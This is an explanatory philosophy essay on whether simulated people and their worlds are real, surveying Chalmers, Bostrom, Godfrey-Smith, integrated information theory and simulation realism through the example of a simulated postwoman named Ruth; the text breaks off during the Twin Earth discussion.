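# Are Simulated People Real, and Are All Universes Equally Real?

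## What does it mean to ask whether a simulated person is real?

A computer simulation is a running computer process whose states track, step by step, the states of something else, such as the planets, the water in a bay or the traffic on a motorway. In principle, a computer could simulate a whole world with people in it, and philosophers disagree about how real those people would be. Some hold that a person inside a simulation would be as real as a person outside it. A few go further and hold that all universes, simulated or not, are equally real. The main objection is that a simulated world depends for its existence on the world that runs the computer, so its reality is only derivative.

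In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known defence of the view that simulated things are real. Others have made claims of equal reality for reasons that have little to do with computers. Justus Buchler, an American metaphysician, held as a general principle that nothing is more real than anything else, and David Lewis held that every way a world could be is a way some concrete world is. These people don't all mean the same thing by "real", and much of the disagreement depends on what the word means.

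### Simulations and the people in them

People made simulations long before they had computers. The Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device about two thousand years old, used about thirty gears to move pointers in step with the Sun and Moon. A modern simulation of the solar system uses an algorithm to update bits so that they keep matching the planets' positions. Nobody can yet do this for a person. In the second chapter of *Reality+*, Chalmers notes that simulations of the cosmos rarely include individual stars, and guesses that reasonably accurate simulations of human brains may arrive within a century.

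So an imaginary case will have to do. Ruth delivers the post in a small town. She has a lemon tree in her yard and, this morning, a toothache. A computer works out from moment to moment what happens in the town, in the tree and in every neuron of Ruth's brain, and an engineer looks after the computer. (Whether Ruth feels the toothache, or only behaves as if she did, is deliberately left open.)

The universe that contains the computer and the engineer is the simulating universe. Ruth's universe, whose history the computer works out, is the simulated universe. One universe can be both. If programmers in Ruth's world build a computer and simulate a town, Ruth's universe simulates theirs while the engineer's simulates hers. A universe that no other universe simulates is at base level. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, David Kipping (2020) describes these universes as a family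 tree. A base civilisation runs some number of simulations, a fraction of the simulated civilisations each run the same number, and this continues until the computing power runs out. If each runs 100 and a tenth of the simulated civilisations run their own, there are 100 simulated universes in the first generation below the base and 1,000 in the next.

Chalmers counts someone as being in a simulation when their senses take input from it and their actions have effects in it. Some of these people, whom he calls "biosims", have a biological brain in the simulating universe. A brain in a vat is one example, and another is Neo in the film *The Matrix*, whose body lies in a pod while a computer feeds his brain. Others are pure sims, who exist wholly inside the simulation, brain included, like Agent Smith in the same film. People argue about whether the spoons around Neo are real, but Neo's own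 reality is not in dispute, because he would wake up in the pod if he were unplugged. Ruth is a pure sim, so she has no body outside the simulation to wake up in if the engineer unplugs her computer.

### Five senses of "real"

Nadine, a character in the television series *Atlanta*, hears about the idea that the world is a simulation and concludes that "we're all fake." Chalmers thinks she is wrong, though that depends on what she means. He distinguishes five things people have meant by "real" and goes through them with examples in the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+*.

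- Something is real if it exists. A tree is real in this sense, and perhaps the number two is as well. Chalmers admits that this doesn't help much, since it only moves the question on to what existing is.
- Something is real if it has causal power, that is, if it can make a difference to other things. The idea goes back to the stranger from Elea in one of Plato's dialogues. The philosopher Steffen Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, contrasts Joe Biden, who can affect the things around him, with Santa Claus, who cannot. Causal power looks like enough to make a thing real, though it may not be necessary (the number two never pushed anything).
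- Something is real if it doesn't depend on anybody's mind. Chalmers borrows a test from the novelist Philip K. Dick: a real thing doesn't go away when you stop believing in it. The water in a mirage fails, because there is nothing to it beyond the traveller's experience. Money is an awkward case, since it depends heavily on people's attitudes and most of us would still call it real.
- Something is real if it isn't an illusion, meaning that it is roughly the way it seems. A newcomer to virtual reality who takes a virtual chair for a physical one is under an illusion. A regular user who takes it for a virtual chair is not.
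- Something is real if it is a genuine instance of its kind. A robot kitten exists, bumps into the furniture and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but most people would deny that it is a real kitten.

Chalmers holds that if we have been in a simulation all along, the trees and tables around us are real in all five senses. He bases this on the structure that a simulation shares with the world it simulates. He says the objects we see through an ordinary headset are real in only four senses, because a virtual kitten is not a genuine kitten. Someone who puts on a headset already knows cars and kittens from outside it, and the virtual ones don't match. But someone who has always lived in a simulation learned the word "tree" from digital trees, so the word refers to those.

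This matters for Ruth's lemon tree, because both Ruth and the engineer can ask whether it is real. When Ruth calls it a real tree, she is in the position of the lifelong inhabitant, so if Chalmers is right, her statement is true and the tree gets the full score of five from her perspective. The engineer, who learned the word "tree" from wooden trees, is more like the person with the headset, and can fairly deny that the thing in the computer is a real tree.

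The five senses of "real" also don't cover everything people have in mind when they rank Ruth below the engineer. Mind-independence comes closest, but Ruth passes that test because she doesn't go away if the engineer stops believing in her. On the ordinary view, she does go away if the engineer cuts the power, and she can pass all five tests despite that dependence.

### Four claims of equality

Someone who tells the engineer that Ruth is "just as real as you are" could mean that the two are equal in existence, in kind, in fundamentality or in worth. Writers who use the phrase "ontological parity" (ontology is the study of what there is) don't always say which they mean.

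Equal existence, the modest claim, is that Ruth exists in the same sense as the engineer. You deny this if you think Ruth is a character in a story the computer helps to tell, as Gandalf is a character in a book. But if you think she is a very complicated pattern of activity in the computer's circuits, you have accepted it, since the circuits and their activity are in the room.

But something can exist without being a person. Koch describes two friends who dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out scenes from *The Lord of the Rings*. The friends exist, can push each other, and don't vanish when bystanders look away. No adult onlooker is fooled, but the friends are still not Gandalf and Frodo. Similarly, Ruth might be an existing process that does everything a postwoman with a toothache would do, without anyone feeling the toothache. Equal kind, the claim that she is a person in the same sense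 as the engineer, therefore needs its own argument. Koch is arguing about virtual reality headsets, and he grants Chalmers the case of a permanent simulation for the sake of argument, but his example still shows that a plain fiction can pass the first four of Chalmers's tests.

Suppose that argument succeeds, and Ruth is a person. She still exists in virtue of what the computer does, and the engineer doesn't exist in virtue of anything Ruth does. Philosophers call this sort of non-causal dependence grounding: a table exists in virtue of its particles, and not the other way round. Equal fundamentality is the claim that neither of the two depends on the other, and on the face of it Ruth fails. Chalmers seems untroubled by this. On a single page of *Reality+* he describes virtual objects as "grounded in a pattern of bits in a computer" and says of virtual and nonvirtual objects that "both are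 equally real". There is no contradiction there, so long as "equally real" is a claim about existing and not about what rests on what. Bucchioni and Declos (2024), in *The Constitution of Virtual Objects*, likewise take it as one reading of Chalmers's realism that virtual things depend for their being on digital ones. (The engineer isn't fundamental either, being made of atoms. The claim is a comparison between the two people.)

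Equal worth is the claim that Ruth matters morally as much as the engineer does, so that her toothache is as bad as the same toothache in the engineer. Equal fundamentality wouldn't establish this. If Ruth's universe existed whether or not any computer was working it out, she and the engineer would be independent of each other. But the engineer and the pebbles on the engineer's driveway are also independent of each other, and nobody infers that they matter equally. Even for two people, you need some further view about what makes anyone matter. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers holds that moral status requires consciousness and that simulated beings could in principle have full moral status. On this view, a being that behaved exactly like a person but had no experiences would have no moral status.

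Chalmers thinks conscious sims have equal worth, even though he describes their world as resting on bits, so denying that a simulated world is fundamental doesn't require denying that its inhabitants have equal worth. He does think the two questions are related. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, his reply to three critics of the book, he separates the claim that the objects in a simulation are real from the claim that life there can be good. The first claim supports the second only by answering the objection that such a life is worthless because it is illusory.

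### Bostrom's count

Much of the current interest in simulated people goes back to 2003, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?". Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our level survive long enough to be able to run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors; almost none of the survivors run a significant number of these simulations; or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

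The argument rests on a simple count. Let f be the share of civilisations that go on to run such simulations, N the average number that each of those runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage. (Bostrom gets f by multiplying the share that survive by the share of survivors who are interested.) If every simulation covers the whole of that early history, then for each civilisation there are on average H unsimulated people and fNH simulated ones. The simulated share of everybody is fNH divided by fNH + H, and H cancels:

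$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{fN}{fN + 1}$$

If one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations, and each of those runs a million, then fN is 1,000 and the share is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. With N still at a million, f would have to fall to one in a million for the share to be a half, and to about one in a hundred million for it to be 1 per cent. This is why the first two of Bostrom's alternatives have to be so extreme.

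Turning the share of people who are simulated into a probability requires assuming that, if you can't tell from your experience which group you are in, your confidence that you are simulated should match that share. Kipping objects that this ignores the chance that nobody ever runs such simulations. He starts by giving that possibility even odds and arrives at a probability of just under 50 per cent that you are simulated, however many simulations there would otherwise be. That result depends mostly on the even odds, and different starting odds would give a different result.

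Counting Ruth and the engineer as one observer each already assumes a kind of parity between them. Bostrom calls this assumption substrate-independence, the idea that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on its material. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers objects that this is far from obvious, and that "Conscious sims are impossible" ought to appear among the alternatives in the conclusion. The objection seems right insofar as the whole result depends on this assumption. If nobody in a simulation has experiences, a million simulations add no observers and the simulated share is zero, whatever f and N are. So the figure of 99.9 per cent can't serve as evidence that simulated people are on a par with the rest of us.

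Bostrom also needs only a narrow parity. Ruth has to exist and have experiences like ours, but she doesn't have to be as fundamental as the engineer, or matter as much, to be counted. Her lemon tree doesn't have to be a genuine tree either. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) expects simulators to save computing power by filling in many details only when somebody looks.

Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and declines to name a number. One of the questions in the FAQ is whether a simulated world would fail to be "really real". In a three-sentence answer, he writes that "no clarity is gained" by putting it that way. The world we experience would be only a part of reality, which would also contain the computer, the civilisation that built it, and perhaps many other simulations. This implies that Ruth's town and the engineer's office exist equally,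 since both are parts of one reality. It doesn't settle the other three claims, because parts of one reality can differ in kind and in worth, and one part can depend on another. For the metaphysics, Bostrom refers the reader to Chalmers.

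## Is a simulated person someone, or only an imitation of someone?

Descartes found that he could doubt almost everything, including his own body, but not that he existed, since something had to be doing the doubting. The same argument works for Ruth, the simulated postwoman. Suppose she feels a toothache but is wrong about everything else. She has no tooth, her town doesn't exist, and the engineer loaded her memories of yesterday into the computer this morning. The ache is still there, and someone must be feeling it. So if Ruth feels anything at all, she exists as someone who feels, which is much more than existing as a pattern of activity in a computer.

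But only Ruth can use this argument to establish that she exists, and only if she is conscious. The engineer can't use it to tell whether she is, because a computer that tracked a brain's every neuron without producing any experience would still output "I think, therefore I am." So the engineer needs to know whether a simulated brain can be conscious, and asking Ruth can't settle that.

Bostrom assumed that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Chalmers published an argument for this long before *Reality+*.

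### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience), defends the principle of organisational invariance. On this principle, if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. To specify a functional organisation, you list the components, their possible states, how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the current states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on those states. You don't specify what the components are made of. The grain is fine enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain, and that silicon could in principle have the same organisation.

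Many people find this hard to believe. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could be organised like a brain, and thought it bizarre that a group mind would result. John Searle made the same objection about a system of water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. Since trading intuitions does little to settle the question, he looks at the cases in between.

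Suppose that a silicon copy of you, which David Chalmers calls Robot, feels nothing. Now replace one of your neurons with a chip that takes in the same signals and gives out the same ones. Replace its neighbour too, and connect the two chips directly. Carry on until no neurons are left. Your organisation stays the same at every step, so you keep saying and doing what you would have anyway. But you start with rich experience and, if the copy feels nothing, end with none.

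Suppose a person's neurons are replaced one by one with silicon chips that do the same job, and the result, which Chalmers calls Robot, is not conscious. Consciousness must then have either vanished suddenly or faded along the way. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, would make the difference between a full field of experience and nothing, and Chalmers argues that no known law of nature has a jump like that in it. If it faded, someone partway through the process, whom he calls Joe, could be at a basketball game, exclaiming at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complaining of a throbbing headache, while experiencing only tepid pink and the mildest twinge. Joe would be rational and paying attention, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this much harder to accept than the conclusion that Robot is conscious.

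Searle imagined a patient who, partway through having their neurons replaced, is going blind and wants to scream, but hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers answers that no part of the brain could support this horror, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done in the intact brain, where they supported thoughts about basketball.

At most, this shows that the copy feels something. To argue that it feels the same thing, Chalmers adds a switch. Suppose you see red where your silicon copy sees blue, and your brain is replaced with silicon a tenth at a time. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. Now suppose the silicon version of the tenth that separates them is installed in your head next to the original, with a switch that selects one or the other.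 If you flip it back and forth, the apple on your desk should turn from red to blue and back again. But your organisation is the same either way, so you show no surprise. Chalmers thinks it absurd that your experience could change like this, under your full attention, without your noticing.

The argument so far concerns a brain made of chips, but Ruth is simulated by a processor that goes through her neurons in turn, works out what each does next, and writes down the result. To extend the argument to her, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, each doing one neuron's job. Fewer and fewer people then do the work, keeping written records of the neurons they look after, until only one clerk is left. He says that if the causal organisation survives among the records, so does the experience, though it belongs to the whole system and not to the clerk. This is probably the least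 secure part of the argument, because chips act on each other directly, whereas the records affect each other only through the clerk.

Chalmers offers the argument as a reason to find his principle plausible, not as a proof, and there are ways to resist it. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that the principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons and the like are conscious. The laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the right organisation. In that case Ruth would feel nothing, even though the principle was true.

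Joe's case also raises a worry. Our belief that rational people are usually right about their own experience comes from dealing with people who have ordinary brains. Someone who thinks Robot's reports are worthless has no obvious reason to trust Joe's, which come half from silicon. That person would expect the usual link between feeling and reporting to break in a case like Joe's. Joe is still strange, but the argument will persuade undecided people more than people who already think silicon can't feel.

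### How good does the copy have to be?

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, objects to an earlier step, the claim that the organisation stays the same. Chalmers opens his discussion of digital minds in *Reality+* with a "perfect simulation" of a brain, one that includes every physical process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, asks how exact the timing would have to be. If a chip fires a millisecond later than the neuron did, or even a tenth of a millisecond later, that is a tiny difference. He sees no point at which differences start to count, only more or less functional similarity.

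If he is right, the chips never preserve the organisation exactly, so they don't preserve behaviour exactly either. A hand lands a millimetre to one side, or a word comes out slightly late. Experience could then change along with the behaviour, "First a little, then a lot." Chalmers's puzzle about Joe depends on everything else staying fixed while the experience fades, but on this account the organisation and behaviour change slightly too.

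Godfrey-Smith also thinks a computer would leave out the brain's slow electrical oscillations. He draws on the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, who thinks that two kinds of process matter in brains, the firing of neurons and slower oscillations over large areas, caused by ions moving rhythmically across cell membranes. The oscillations make firing more or less likely, and firing alters the oscillations. A neuron that fires at one moment acts as part of one group of cells, and at another as part of a different group. Godfrey-Smith's "bet" is that experience depends on both processes. A program could store the strength of the oscillation at every point on a grid and update the numbers very quickly, but this would only represent an oscillation, and he thinks experience would require an actual one.

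Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a simulated person doesn't have to duplicate any actual human being. It only has to be humanlike, meaning some way that a human being might have been. Brains are noisy, and any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later than it did, with the person still behaving sensibly afterwards. So the simulation only needs to be accurate to within that noise. As for the oscillations, he says the parts of a computer really do affect one another in oscillating patterns, so the dynamics are present in the machine "at least at a certain level of abstraction". He adds that the replacement argument also needs only humanlike behaviour, provided nothing very odd happens, such as patients announcing that their experience is fading.

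Godfrey-Smith (2024) replies in *Simulation Scenarios* that this misunderstands his objection. He was objecting to the argument that simulated people would be conscious, not claiming that they would have to be perfect copies. He quotes *Reality+* to show that the argument does start from perfect simulations.

He seems right about that. A rough copy would be enough if we already knew that humanlike simulations were conscious, but the replacement argument is supposed to establish this, and its force came from holding function exactly constant. Still, much of the argument survives. The differences Godfrey-Smith describes are milliseconds and millimetres, no bigger than the variation in anyone's brain from one minute to the next. It would be very strange if Joe lost most of his headache while his complaints about it changed only by milliseconds. Inexact timing isn't enough to explain that. You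 also need something like the view that oscillations matter in themselves, which Godfrey-Smith presents as a bet.

Godfrey-Smith puts the probability that "conscious humanlike sims" are possible, in a broad sense, at 10 per cent. Chalmers had suggested that even a sceptic should allow that figure, along with another 10 per cent for people creating such sims in large numbers. Godfrey-Smith thinks the second figure is far too high, but it bears on whether we ourselves are in a simulation, and the first is the relevant one for Ruth. Chalmers favours the functionalist view that consciousness depends on organisation, and accepts that biological views are serious possibilities.

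### Existing for oneself

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory starts, as Descartes did, from the existence of consciousness, which it calls its "zeroth axiom". It implies that Ruth, on an ordinary computer, is nobody. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) lists five features that, according to the theory, every experience has. The first, intrinsicality, is that an experience exists for the person who has it, independently of any outside observer. Tononi and his collaborators infer that whatever physical thing underlies an experience must have a matching feature.

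Tononi and Koch (2015) argue in *Consciousness* that there is no point in saying something exists if nothing can affect it and it can affect nothing. On their account, a thing exists from its own perspective only if it affects itself, and does so as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. To test this, you cut the system in two where the cut matters least and see whether anything is lost. In the current version of the theory, the result is a number written φ<sub>s</sub>. If it is zero, the system is only a collection of parts. A set of units that maximises φ<sub>s</sub> is called a complex, and a second number, Φ, adds up all the causal structure inside it. According to the theory, Φ is the quantity of consciousness.

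Tononi and Koch directly deny that all systems, simulated or not, are equally real. They write that the more integrated information a system has, the more it can claim to exist "in a fuller sense". On their view, existence comes in degrees, and a system with no integrated information doesn't exist in its own right.

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised March 2025), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues worked out in full a small case of a computer simulating another system. The target system has four units, P, Q, R and S, each either on or off. The computer has 117 units of the same kind. Four registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and other units hold a table of the target's rules. A selector uses the current state and the table to find the next state, which a buffer holds until a clock lets the registers change. The computer takes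 eight updates to do what the target does in one, but both go through the same sequence of states however long they run.

The target and the computer simulating it have very different causal structures. The target is a single complex with a Φ of 391.25 (a figure reproduced in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a survey of theories of consciousness by Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). The computer as a whole has a φ<sub>s</sub> of zero and divides into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. The researchers then had the computer simulate a different four-unit system, which it did just as faithfully. The new target's causal structure was very different from the first one's, but the computer still had only simple structures like those it had before. Grouping the computer's units into larger components didn't reproduce the target's structure either. Findlay and colleagues conclude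 that a digital computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

On this theory, the engineer's computer is a physical thing like any other and contains a great many tiny complexes, but no postwoman. Ruth exists only for people who look at its output and interpret it as somebody's life.

The problem is the causal structure of the hardware, not silicon or simulation as such. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, say that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic machines, whose physical parts are connected somewhat as neurons are, would qualify. So if the engineer moved Ruth from an ordinary computer to one of these, that might bring her into existence, and moving her back would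 then end her, though nothing she said would change either time.

As evidence, the four-unit case has limits. It is a calculation within the theory, so it shows what follows if the theory is true. Chandaria and colleagues add that the computer and the target share their behaviour but not their algorithm. A functionalist who thinks that experience depends on the algorithm never had to say that these two were alike. (Chalmers might have to say more. Read every eighth update, the four registers depend on one another much as P, Q, R and S do, which is close to his definition of the same organisation. Tononi's side would answer that a component counts only if it has integrated causal power of its own.)

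There are also objections to the theory as a whole. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that it implies a large enough version of a simple circuit for decoding error-correcting codes would be vastly more conscious than any human. In a rebuttal that Aaronson posted, Tononi accepts that even a plain grid of logic gates could be conscious and attributes our surprise to our intuitions. His answer is consistent, but it means that a big enough grid of gates is someone and a complete simulation of a human brain isn't. People who are unsure whether Ruth is someone may reasonably be more sure that the grid isn't.

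Another objection, called the unfolding argument, concerns testing. You can "unfold" a network with feedback loops into a larger one that has no loops and gives the same outputs. The theory assigns zero to the unfolded version. But researchers find out what people experience from what they say and which buttons they press, and those would be the same for both networks, so it's hard to see how an experiment could confirm that only one is conscious. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes the argument as still under debate. Supporters of the theory can point to a measure it inspired, based on how the brain's electrical activity responds to a magnetic pulse, which distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients very reliably. That is good evidence about human brains. But Marshall and colleagues suggest that function and causal structure probably go together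 in humans because of how we evolved, so results from patients can't show which of the two Ruth would need.

The roboticist Murray Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, used the replacement argument against the theory's verdict about simulated brains. The theory can answer this objection because it already implies that experience can change abruptly. Tononi and Koch predict that if you gradually weakened the fibres joining the two halves of a brain, one mind would suddenly split into two. Chalmers thought sudden changes of this sort too implausible to take seriously, but someone who accepts them for split brains can also accept them for Joe.

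### What a simulation would have to share with a brain

Recent work has concentrated on which features of a brain a simulation would need to have. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept Tononi's demand that whatever matters for consciousness must belong to the system itself, but argue that a simulation could meet it. They distinguish a machine that carries out the brain's computation from one whose states an observer merely interprets as a brain's. The machine must carry out the computation for every input it might get, not just on one recorded run, and the states that do the computing must be real divisions in the machine, so that interfering with them changes what it does. If consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, anything organised this way is conscious, even if it is a simulation.

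They don't claim that any existing computer passes. They conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify the structure it lacks. Pointing out that it is a simulation, as Searle did when he remarked that a simulated storm gets nothing wet, isn't enough. Findlay and colleagues meet this challenge by saying exactly what is missing and measuring it.

Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, considers the possibility that consciousness depends on being alive. On his account, feelings come from the brain's predictions about the state of the body. The brain uses these predictions to keep variables such as heart rate and blood sugar within the range the body needs to survive. Ruth's simulated brain tries to control her simulated heart rate, but nothing in the computer depends on that heart rate to stay alive.

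Block has more recently proposed what he calls the meat hypothesis, that experience may need the mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations as well as the computations themselves. His evidence, as Chandaria and colleagues describe it, comes from comb jellies, which may have been the first animals. At one stage of life their nervous system is almost entirely electrical, whereas later animals, including humans, pass signals between neurons chemically. The comb jelly lineage never produced strong candidates for consciousness. This evidence is suggestive at best, because comb jellies differ from us in many other ways and one lineage is a very small sample.

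Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth and several researchers at Google DeepMind, sort the theories by the level at which they place consciousness: outward behaviour, the algorithm, the physical causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its surroundings. When they apply this scheme to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how the theories are weighted and the evidence is interpreted. People can dispute whether a language model has the right algorithm, but a sufficiently faithful simulation of Ruth's brain would have the right behaviour and algorithm by construction. Nearly all the remaining disagreement would therefore be about the other three levels.

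This also means that the engineer can't settle the question by adding detail. If Ruth's program tracked every ion in her brain, Godfrey-Smith's worry about timing would mostly go away. But the ions would still be numbers in memory, updated by the same processor. Tononi would still require different hardware, and Seth might require something alive.

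## Would the things around a simulated person be real?

Suppose Ruth is conscious after all. She looks out of the kitchen window and sees the lemon tree in her yard. Most people would at first say she is mistaken, because there is no tree, only a computer in somebody's office. If they are right, she is also mistaken about the yard, the letters in her bag and her own hands, and nothing she did would reveal the mistake.

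Philosophers have long used cases like this to argue that we know nothing about the world outside our minds. Descartes imagined an evil demon who produces all our sensations, and a computer could do the same. The argument is that you can't know that you aren't in a simulation, and if you are in one, you have no hands, so you can't know that you have hands. Whoever wrote the DVD blurb for *The Matrix* took the middle step for granted and called the everyday world "a hoax".

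In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) argued that the middle step is wrong, although it had seemed obvious to him until shortly before. His view, now known as simulation realism, is that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real and most of our ordinary beliefs about them are true. In *Reality+* he gives three arguments for it, which concern what things might be made of, what makes something a photon, and the structure of physical theories.

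Simulation realism is a claim about what follows if *we* are in a simulation. The matching claim about Ruth is that she is right when she says "There's a lemon tree in my yard", even though the engineer can deny that there is a tree in the computer.

### A world made of bits

Many religious people believe that someone outside our universe created it. A few scientists, among them Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram, have suggested that physics rests on computation, and that beneath quarks and electrons are bits that change according to simple rules. Neither belief is a reason to doubt that trees exist. If we discovered bits beneath quarks and electrons, we would learn something surprising about these particles, as we did from quantum mechanics, but trees would still be made of quarks and electrons.

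Combining the two ideas gives the claim that someone outside our universe created it by setting up the computation beneath it. In *Reality+*, Chalmers calls this the it-from-bit creation hypothesis, after the slogan that physical things ("its") come from bits. He argues that if we are in a simulation, this hypothesis is true, and if it is true, so are most of our ordinary beliefs. Because the 2003 version was about brains in vats, it also included the claim that our minds lie outside physical space and interact with it, as Descartes thought. Ruth's brain is inside the simulation, so her case doesn't need this claim, but it does need a simulated brain to have a mind.

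It is hard to deny that our ordinary beliefs would still be true if our world had been created and were made of bits. The dispute is about whether a simulation would be such a world. A critic can say that it would not, because bits beneath physics would make up electrons, whereas the bits in the engineer's computer only keep track of electrons that don't exist.

Chalmers answers with two principles. First, any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to underlie real physics. It must have an element for every particle, and each element must change as its particle does, so it has all the causal complexity needed to underlie physics. Second, if a computation could underlie physics, it could do so no matter what carries it out. Suppose we found that the bits underlying electrons rested on something deeper. We would not stop believing in electrons if we learned that somebody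 had built this deeper thing or had meant it as a simulation.

The second principle is the more contentious, and Chalmers supports it with a judgement about what we would say after such a discovery. The judgement seems right for people who have lived with the electrons in question all their lives. It is much less convincing for the engineer, who has other electrons to compare them with. So the argument works best as a claim about what the inhabitants of a simulation should think.

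Chalmers also requires that the computation cause somebody's experiences in the right way. If a simulation runs in isolation and nobody is connected to it, he says, it is simply a simulation. When no brains in vats are attached, the only people who could be connected are those inside the simulation. It seems to follow that Ruth's tree is real in his sense only if Ruth or one of her neighbours is conscious. If Tononi is right that an ordinary computer running the simulation contains no conscious people, the tree is not real in that sense.

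Some views of consciousness would restrict the argument to brains in vats. Summers and Arvan (2021) argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that being a brain in a vat may be the only way to live in a simulation if either panpsychism or panqualityism is true. Panpsychism holds that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Panqualityism, a related view, holds that matter has basic qualities that can exist without anyone experiencing them. On either view, the argument would still apply to Neo's spoons but might not apply to Ruth's tree.

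### What makes something a photon?

Chalmers argues that a simulation contains physical things ("its") as well as bits, and he uses photons, the particles of light, as an example. He writes, "Photons are whatever play the photon role." If we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role, so photons are digital entities.

The photon role is the list of things that photons do. Physicists introduced the word "photon" for whatever carries light in separate packets, leaves an atom when an electron drops to a lower energy, travels at the speed of light, and can start the process in the eye that leads to seeing.

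Suppose the engineer's program simulates Ruth's town in this much detail, and the sun is shining on a lemon. The computer's memory holds a data structure for each photon that stores its position, direction and energy, and the program updates the position at every step. When a photon's position matches that of a pigment molecule in the lemon's skin, the program may delete the photon and raise the molecule's energy, or it may give the photon a new direction. It mostly deletes photons with the energy of blue light and redirects those with the energy of yellow light. Some redirected photons reach molecules in Ruth's retina. The program then changes the data structures of those molecules, then those of nerve cells, and so on into her visual cortex. If Ruth is conscious, she sees a yellow lemon. If being a photon is only a matter of doing these things, the data structures are photons.

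But nothing in the office travels from the Sun to a lemon, and a simulated photon's position is only a number that changes. So the data structure plays the photon role only if "travels" and "position" also stand for whatever plays their roles in the simulation. Reinterpreting the photon requires reinterpreting space too, which is why the hardest objections to Chalmers are about space.

Another difficulty concerns mass. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, considers a perfect simulation of the Empire State Building, which has a mass of 331 million kilograms. The simulation might run on circuitry weighing a few grams, so playing the role of mass doesn't seem to be enough to make something heavy. Chalmers answers that mass is the property that plays the role *for us*, meaning the one that governs the objects we observe and causes our experiences. He compares it with heat,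 which is the motion of molecules because that motion causes sensations of warmth in our world. If something else had turned out to cause them, that would have been heat. So for an engineer outside the simulation, mass is a physical property, and nothing in the simulated building has 331 million kilograms of it, while for a simulated New Yorker, mass is a property of data structures, and the building has a large amount of it.

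Critics have also asked whether digital entities really have the effects that photons and other physical things have. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed that most beliefs of people in the Matrix would be true, but not their beliefs about causes, such as that germs cause disease. Chalmers replies that one part of a computer's state really does cause another, so virtual germs cause virtual disease.

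It is less clear which digital entity a virtual thing is. Fraser points out that Chalmers allows duplicate data structures on different computers to make up one digital object, and that his position implies some digital objects could survive the abrupt replacement of all their data structures. Fraser finds no good analogy for this among physical objects. If the engineer ran Ruth's town on two machines in sync, it would be hard to say whether her lemon was one thing or two. In 2003, Chalmers answered a similar question by pointing out that no precise part of the quantum wavefunction is a chair, yet we don't conclude that there are no chairs. That is a good reply to the complaint that a virtual chair has blurred edges, but Fraser's cases of duplication and total replacement are stranger.

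A simulation might also contain nothing that plays the photon role. In the Futures Podcast's *Virtual Reality is Genuine Reality w/ David Chalmers*, Chalmers concedes that objects in today's virtual reality contain no cells, molecules or atoms, though he thinks a simulation of an entire universe could in principle include them. If the engineer's program skipped from the lemon's colour straight to the signals in Ruth's optic nerve, Ruth would be wrong to say that light consists of photons. Chalmers accepts this, saying that a simulation that tracks only large objects would have tables with mass but might have no microscopic things at all. Ruth would still be right about her tree, because trees have their own role, which includes having bark, bearing fruit and blocking the view.

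Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, objects that Chalmers's case depends on idealising simulations as perfect and permanent. This is partly fair. Chalmers says that his claim is about perfect simulations, and that many ordinary beliefs might be false in a small or deceptive one. But the lemon tree can be real even if the simulation is imperfect. Permanence, or at least a long history, matters more, because it determines what people's words mean.

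### What Ruth means by "tree"

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and tastes like water, is made of a different chemical, XYZ. Chalmers, in *The Externalist and the Structuralist Responses To Skepticism*, uses the case to explain externalism, the view that what we mean depends partly on our surroundings. When Oscar, who lives on Earth, says "water", he refers to H<sub>2</sub>O, but when Twin Oscar says it on Twin Earth, he refers to XYZ. So Twin Oscar is right when he says "There's water in the lake", even though the lake contains no H<sub>2</sub>O.

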